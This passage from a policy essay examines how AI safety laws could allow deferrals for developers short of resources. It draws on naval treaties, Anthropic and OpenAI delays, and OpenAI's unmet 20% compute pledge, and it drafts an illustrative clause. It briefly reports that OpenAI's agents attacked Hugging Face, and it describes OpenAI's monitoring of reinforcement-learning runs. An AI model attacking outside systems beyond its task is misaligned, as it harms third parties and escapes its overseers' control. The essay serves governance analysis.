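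The same arithmetic weakens the claim that caution is useless unless everyone joins. If one of the five developers cuts its own risk from 2% to 0.2%, the total falls to about 7.9%, even if the other four do nothing. The claim is stronger for misuse, where the developers' risks overlap.

A careful developer can make the world safer by staying in the race if it influences its rivals enough. Suppose it carries a 1% risk and its four rivals carry 2% each. If it left, the total risk would fall from about 8.7% to 7.8%. To offset the risk it adds by staying, it must persuade or help each rival to cut its risk from 2% to about 1.75%, which seems achievable. But if it postpones its safeguards and becomes as risky as the others, it must get each of them down to about 1.5%. Postponement therefore doubles the reduction it needs from each rival, and probably makes it a less persuasive example.

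Amodei says he asks recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then almost always become much more interested in that practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) calls this a "cool dynamic" but objects that Anthropic's pursuit of the lead also pushes others to race. Nobody has measured Anthropic's net effect on its rivals, which could be positive or negative.

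### Battleships with an escape clause

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 included a competitor trigger. It limited how many tons of warships Britain, the United States and Japan could have in several classes. If one of them decided that new warships built by a country outside these limits threatened its security, it could build more. It had to tell the others how much more and why, and they could then increase their own fleets in proportion.

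Britain, the United States and France signed a second treaty in March 1936, the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*. Its stated purposes included reducing the dangers of naval competition and exchanging information about new ships. It limited battleships to 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns. Japan had left the conference in January and Italy refused to sign, so the negotiators added exceptions. The limit on guns could rise to 16 inches if Japan or Italy still refused to sign after 1 April 1937. A party could also exceed the treaty's limits if another country built an oversized ship and the party's security required a response.

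Japan and Italy did not sign, and the United States used the exception for guns. It had designed its two North Carolina-class battleships so that it could swap 14-inch guns for 16-inch ones. After the swap, the ships' armour could not withstand 16-inch shells. Britain kept its 14-inch guns because it needed the ships and a redesign would have delayed them by 18 months. In 1938 the parties raised the limit on battleships to 45,000 tons, and the Americans began designing the Iowa class to that size. The treaty effectively ended when war broke out in September 1939.

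This history gives supporters of a trigger some encouragement. The parties replaced one limit with another instead of abandoning limits, and Britain did not use an exception merely because it could. Without the exceptions, the treaty might not have existed. But the limits on guns and size only went up, and countries that had never accepted them could trigger an increase. The American designs also show that one party prepared to use an exception before it was available. Because war would have ended almost any naval treaty, the case cannot show how long the arrangement might otherwise have lasted.

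The comparison with AI fails in an important way because matching a rival's battleships restored some protection. A larger American battleship could help defend the United States against a larger Japanese one. But if developer A drops its monitor because B has none, A's model adds a second danger without protecting anyone from B's. A could answer that defenders need its model quickly, but that is an argument for giving them early access, not for releasing the model to everyone without a monitor. Battleships also take years to build and are hard to hide, whereas a developer can train a model in secret.

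### The delays of late 2026

On 30 November 2026, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), the delay was mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and no security incident had prompted it. Anthropic also said it would experiment with waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable.

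Neither measure depended on what rivals did. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which is probably a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research continued during the delay.

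The group expects the 14-day wait to have a larger effect. It estimates that if Anthropic kept to the wait throughout the period of rapid progress, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. These are medians from a speculative model, and they do not measure the benefit of better security for the weights.

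Amodei and the group were measuring different things. If waiting six weeks loses a developer much of its lead but slows dangerous capabilities by only three days, a developer that waits alone gives up a lot for little benefit, which helps the case for postponement. If the developer also loses little, it can hardly claim that waiting six weeks for a safeguard would lose it the race. Anthropic's experience with its earlier Mythos model supports the second possibility. It held Mythos back from February to June, which Amodei said probably lost it "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", and it remained one of the leading developers.

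Outsiders cannot easily verify any of this. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, and that the company alone decides when its security work is good enough. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the blogger accepts that there was some delay. Anthropic's latest products still came out on 9 November. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, but this is weak evidence that investors welcomed the delay, because index funds also had to buy the shares that day.

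OpenAI responded the same day with its own proposals. It said it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost", and promised to publish a measure of its models' progress that it considers commercially sensitive. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written in September that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. He added that developers need not wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before they begin.

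Two leading rivals therefore each delayed work without any guarantee that the other would do the same, which counts against the claim that a developer can never risk waiting alone. But OpenAI pointed to a pause it had already made instead of announcing a new one to match Anthropic's. Both delays were also short, and a company that accepts a six-week delay might still refuse a six-month one.

Amodei thinks a longer slowdown needs coordination. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, and that developers who slowed together would not have to sacrifice commercial advantage. Lifland wants to go further and pause AI research as soon as possible while negotiating with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume research, but go as slowly as possible without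 losing. His condition for resuming is also a competitor trigger, but it would apply between states and only after an attempt at agreement.

### Evidence that would favour each side

Most of the evidence so far concerns short delays by companies near the front. The table lists observations that would tell us more.

| Event | It favours allowing postponement if … | It favours refusing it if … |
|---|---|---|
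| A careful developer delays alone for several months | its rivals carry on, and it loses the staff, customers and influence it needs to improve their safeguards | its rivals slow down too, or it soon recovers its position |
| A developer uses a competitor clause | outsiders confirm the rival's lapse, and the developer restores the safeguard when the rival adds one | outsiders find no lapse, or other developers cite the weakened safeguard to justify weakening theirs |
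| Developers prepare for a new safety duty | those with a way out prepare as early as those without one | those with a way out spend less or start later |
| A model approaches a threshold that requires costly safeguards | developers with no exception are more likely to deny that it has crossed the threshold | developers report its abilities just as honestly whether or not they have an exception |

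Press coverage might be enough to judge a long delay. Judging how far in advance developers prepare, or how honestly they classify their models, would require comparing internal information from several companies.

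## How can a clause allow for scarce resources without becoming an escape?

Developers that cannot install a required safeguard on time will say they need longer, but so will some that would rather not install it. Nine drafting choices, each with a drawback, help a regulator to tell them apart or make delay less attractive to a developer that could comply.

### What cannot wait

The clause should list a core of safeguards that no developer may postpone, so that developers cannot spend an extension only planning. For the duty to secure model weights, the core might include a study of how a thief could reach them, strict limits on who can copy them and a log of every access. Such a list can be specific. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company redesigned its research systems after its agents attacked Hugging Face, so that breaking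 into one workload would not by itself give access to the internet. When monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are supposed to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. An inspector could check both measures. The drawbacks are that a core makes entry more expensive for small companies and that a fixed list goes out of date.

A non-regression rule stops a developer from removing one safeguard to free resources for another, but it can also discourage experiments. Anthropic's recent voluntary measures, including its 14-day wait before using a new model for capabilities research, are experiments and not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. A company that could never drop such a measure might not try it. The rule should therefore protect only legally required safeguards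 and let a developer replace one with another that the regulator accepts as equally good.

The developer should also file a plan with dated milestones, such as moving all its weights to an isolated cluster by 1 June. Anthropic's safety roadmap has specific goals too, but as Williams and Freund note, the company says they are not hard commitments. Under the clause, missing a milestone would end the extension. Engineers who discover in March that their method doesn't work may then finish it anyway to meet the date, so the regulator should be able to approve a change of plan, but only before the milestone falls due.

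### Who decides, and on what proof

Someone other than the developer should decide whether it gets more time. Critics of AI regulation doubt that an outsider would decide any better. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports an objection from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil. He argues that the regulator is the single point of failure in Amodei's plans, because Amodei explains how to align AI but not how to align the officials who could block it. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, alleges with little evidence that Anthropic has built or funded the only organisations able to audit developers. A statute can guard against that danger by excluding evaluators with financial ties to the applicant or its rivals, and by allowing appeals. Lifland thinks contested judgements are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment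 is immature, but he still prefers the government's judgement to the companies'.

The applicant should carry the burden of proof, since it has the accounts and the test results. If the regulator has not decided by its deadline, the application should fail. Otherwise an understaffed regulator would grant extensions by doing nothing. These rules are hard on honest applicants, especially small ones without lawyers, so the regulator should have to decide quickly and publish a standard application form.

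A developer should give public notice before it relies on an extension. Under California's SB 53, a developer may explain a change to its framework up to 30 days afterwards, when customers may already be using an unprotected model. But a notice that describes a weakness in detail would help thieves. For security, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* sensibly suggests that developers describe their programme publicly at a high level and give a government agency the details on request. A notice of delay could name the missing safeguard and the date it is due, with the technical description given only to the regulator.

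### What the delay should cost

During an extension, the developer should limit what it does with the model, for example by serving only vetted customers or keeping fewer copies of the weights. But limits on a single model may do little to slow the company. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted its Astra models to more secure research systems. Over the following week, its reinforcement learning work used 59.2% less computing power for Astra-class models but 17.2% more for other models, which offset about 85% of the fall, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

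These percentages imply that for every 100 units of computing power Astra-class models had been using, the others were using about 293. Astra-class models lost 59 units and the others gained about 50, so the total fell by only about 2%. That is acceptable if the purpose was to contain Astra. But if a legislature wants delay to slow a developer's progress, it must limit more than the model in question.

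A long-stop date, after which no extension is allowed, prevents a series of short extensions from becoming an exemption. But it may also force a developer to withdraw a useful model when the safeguard is a month from completion. A legislature can reduce that risk by setting a late date and tightening the interim limits as the date approaches.

The last choice is a charge equal to what the developer gains by complying late. Developer A, in the earlier example, would gain up to £210 million by releasing its model six months before the monitor was ready. An automatic charge of £210 million would remove that gain. A fine that A had only a one-in-four chance of paying would have to be £840 million to have the same effect. The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1977 used this idea, requiring some late polluters to pay at least what the delay was worth to them. However, it is difficult to estimate profits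 the developer would not otherwise have made. A charge also cannot reverse a research lead, and a company may come to see it as the price of a permit, so the regulator must remain free to refuse a deferral.

### Measuring resources: OpenAI's 20% pledge

A law could avoid arguments about "available resources" by requiring developers to devote a fixed share of some resource to safety. OpenAI made a promise of this kind on 5 July 2023, when it announced a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI much more intelligent than people. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date", and OpenAI gave itself four years.

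OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after less than a year, when both its leaders had resigned. It had about 25 members. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people familiar with the team's work, who said it never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for more chips. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Tech Brew later relayed a *New Yorker* report that the team got only about 1–2%, on the oldest hardware.

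It would still have been hard to prove that OpenAI had broken its promise. According to one of Kahn's sources, nobody told the team whether the pledge meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year. The company could have provided 1% or 2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth, so nobody could have been sure of a breach until July 2027. It was also unclear which teams the computing power was for. The announcement dedicated it to the problem of alignment and expected OpenAI's other teams to contribute, so the company could have counted the computing power they used.

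Another weakness was that the pledge was fixed at a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so its share of the total would shrink as the company bought more chips. If capacity grew tenfold, the pledge would cover only 2% of it.

In August 2026, OpenAI gave another figure of about 20%, this time for a requirement rather than a promise to spend. It now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning runs and evaluations in which models at or above a certain capability use tools. Automated detectors check the model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more powerful systems. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use when they run. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has said it will not bill customers for this. The requirement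 does not fulfil the 2023 pledge, because monitoring is not alignment research and the percentage applies only to the work that OpenAI monitors. But an outsider could test the monitoring by planting dangerous behaviour and checking whether an alert follows within half an hour of the system surfacing it, which is OpenAI's target.

Other input measures have similar problems. If developers must spend a share of revenue, a company with no sales has to spend nothing, and a developer can meet a staffing quota by changing job titles. Even accurate figures don't show whether the work succeeded. Diario TI reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and has fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. Those efforts are substantial, but a thief could still exploit a single problem that Anthropic missed.

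An outcome standard states what the safeguard must achieve, such as keeping a skilled team of testers away from the model's weights for 30 days. A developer can use a cheaper method if it finds one, but heavy spending doesn't count as compliance if the safeguard fails the test. However, testers can't reproduce every attack by a state, and some dangers have no good test yet. Input measures are more useful in those cases. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could promise minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, which would at least show that someone was working on them.

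A law should define the duty by its outcome wherever a test for that outcome exists, and consider a developer's resources only when the developer asks for more time. "Resources" should cover everything the developer and its affiliates control, including chips, engineers and money already set aside for training.

### When a rival is faster

A competitor's conduct should not be a ground for relief. If a developer has lost so many customers to a rival that it cannot pay for a safeguard, it can already apply on the basis of its resources. A competitor trigger would add relief only for developers that could comply. The threat that rivals will get relief may deter a developer from rushing when only other developers can enforce restraint, but it is unnecessary when a regulator can stop the developer that rushes.

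A developer's speed is also poor evidence that it is careless. Constantin reports that when OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August 2026, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down. Anthropic may have been less cautious, but it may also have had better controls or no comparable model. A clause that let OpenAI end its pause early because Anthropic had carried on would have applied whichever of these explanations was true.

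The better remedy is to let a developer report the rival and require the regulator to respond within a fixed time. If the rival is in breach, the regulator can block its release or training run until it complies. Developers might file complaints to obstruct one another, so the regulator should be able to dismiss weak ones quickly and penalise false ones.

This remedy fails when the rival is abroad. Hot Air objects that Amodei's proposed law would bind only American companies, while the newest model from the Chinese developer Moonshot is 0.6 points behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index. Amodei would combine domestic rules with controls on chip exports and limits on China's remote access to data centres. These measures may slow foreign developers without making them more careful. If they prove inadequate, the legislature rather than a single company should decide whether to postpone a deadline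 for everyone, because it answers to voters for the added risk.

Competition can also tighten a duty. Anthropic has voluntarily promised to try to match a rival's better safeguard at similar cost, and Williams and Freund encourage other companies to do the same. A statute could go further by giving developers six months to match the results of a rival's safeguard, by any method, once a regulator had confirmed that it worked in normal use. The cost of catching up would put rivals at a temporary disadvantage, which would reward the first developer for investing in safety. But the rule would need a cost limit, or the richest developer could set a standard that only it could afford. The regulator would also need a way to learn about safeguards that developers keep secret.

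### Proposals now on the table

Amodei set out five principles for American legislation in November 2026. They would apply only to frontier companies:

- Developers would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block an unacceptably risky release, training run or internal use.
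- Every frontier company would give embedded evaluators access similar to an employee's.
- A developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of later ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait.
- The agency would set capability thresholds and block models that crossed them without matching improvements in safety and security.

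The last two principles reverse the usual deferral clause by delaying the model until the safeguard is ready. A developer short of money therefore has to move more slowly but may not weaken its safeguards. Neither principle contains a competitor trigger, but the waiting period might still affect rivals unequally. If "significantly more capable" means more capable than anything else in the industry, a company that was catching up could use its new model immediately while the leader had to wait.

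Some critics think this is too weak. Lifland supports the waiting period but estimates that 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by a median of only about two months, even if it began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement in a model. He believes it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very low. His group also prefers a cap on the computing power companies use for AI research. Amodei rejects a cap and favours blocking dangerous models instead. OpenAI's experience with Astra supports Lifland on this point, because blocking one model left the company's computers free for other work. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want a permanent ban on "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

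Others suspect that the rules would protect Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted this accusation in June, when the company published an earlier plan. Hot Air reports that sample legislation Anthropic circulated in Congress defined frontier models as those trained with 10^25 operations, about a hundredth of what today's leading models use. If so, the law could cover smaller companies that Amodei says he wants to leave alone, though his essay doesn't specify a training threshold.

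Amodei also wants a federal law to set minimum standards that states can exceed, and wants developers to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with both points. But Diario TI notes that a draft Anthropic bill that became public in October would have overridden state laws. It also cites Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, who says the company's lobbying aims at minimal oversight. The text of a bill will be better evidence than the essay or the criticism.

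OpenAI published a rival plan on the same day as Amodei's essay. According to Diario TI, it relies on standards that companies agree among themselves and gives government no specific role. Under such a plan, the largest developers could decide how much time their smaller competitors get to comply. In June, OpenAI had instead proposed a national law that would override state laws. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes that proposal for specifying the override far more fully than the thresholds, tests and assessors the system would depend on. If such a law passed, the state duties would end before their replacement was in place.

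Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* proposes a lighter federal law that would require frontier developers to disclose how they evaluate and reduce risks. It identifies these developers by their annual spending on AI research and development, so it would cover well-funded companies without sales, which California's revenue test misses.

| Proposal | Unequal developers | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | The same duties for every frontier company, and none for smaller ones | Models wait for safeguards |
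| Lifland | A national pause stops leaders and followers together | Research resumes if talks with China fail, but as slowly as possible |
| Casar and Sanders | The ban depends on the system, not on the builder's wealth | The ban is permanent |
| Hyperdimensional | Duties depend on research spending | States may not pass certain AI laws for three years |

### An illustrative clause and three applicants

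The following clause is an illustration, not a proposal from any legislature. Another section would set the duty's outcome standard and establish the regulator, called the Authority.

> A developer may not train or deploy a covered model without the required safeguards unless the Authority grants an extension. The developer must prove that it cannot comply sooner using all the resources it and its affiliates control, including those committed to training. An extension takes effect 14 days after publication and lasts at most six months. The Authority may renew it, but not beyond 1 January 2030. During an extension, the developer must keep the core safeguards in the Schedule, weaken no existing safeguard, meet the published milestones and obey the Authority's limits on training and use. It must hand over any profit it makes from the delay. A competitor's conduct is not a ground for an extension,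 but the Authority must investigate credible complaints about competitors within 30 days.

Suppose a small laboratory has $40 million and wants to spend $30 million on a training run, which leaves too little for safeguards costing $15 million. The Authority would refuse an extension, because the laboratory can buy the safeguards and train a smaller model with the remaining $25 million. If the laboratory had only $10 million, with investors due to provide more in four months, it could qualify for an extension. It would still need the core safeguards from the start, and the Authority might limit it to training a less capable model in the meantime.

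In this second case, a laboratory that must hand over all its profit from early sales cannot use that money to finish the safeguard, so the drafter should let it deduct what it spends on compliance. A laboratory that cannot afford even the core duties would need a government loan or access to secure computing facilities.

The rich applicant is developer A, which wants to release its model now because B has released one without a monitor. B's conduct is not grounds for deferral, so A must show that it could not finish the monitor sooner even by moving engineers from its other projects. It will probably fail. If it succeeds, it must accept limits on who uses the model and give up the profit from releasing early, so it has little reason to exaggerate. The Authority must also investigate A's complaint about B. If B is abroad and beyond the Authority's reach, A may lose customers permanently.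 This is the clause's main drawback, and only changing the rules for every developer would prevent it.

Suppose the third applicant must protect against the most capable states, and the necessary chips do not yet exist. No amount of money would let the developer comply today, so it qualifies. Its milestones might include ordering and testing prototypes, while the Authority limits how capable a model the developer may train and how many copies of the weights it may keep. Other developers would be in the same position, and the Authority could save time by hearing their applications together.

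The extensions would end on 1 January 2030 even if the chips were late. The SL5 Task Force's target is 2028 or 2029, so even on schedule developers might be ready only just in time, and hardware projects often overrun. If the chips were late, the developer would have to withdraw its model, though the model might be no more dangerous than it was the day before. A legislature could move the date, but developers might then expect it to move again. The date might also matter less than it appears to, because once one company showed that the safeguard worked and others could buy it, those others could no longer prove that they were unable to comply, and the Authority would have no grounds to renew their extensions.
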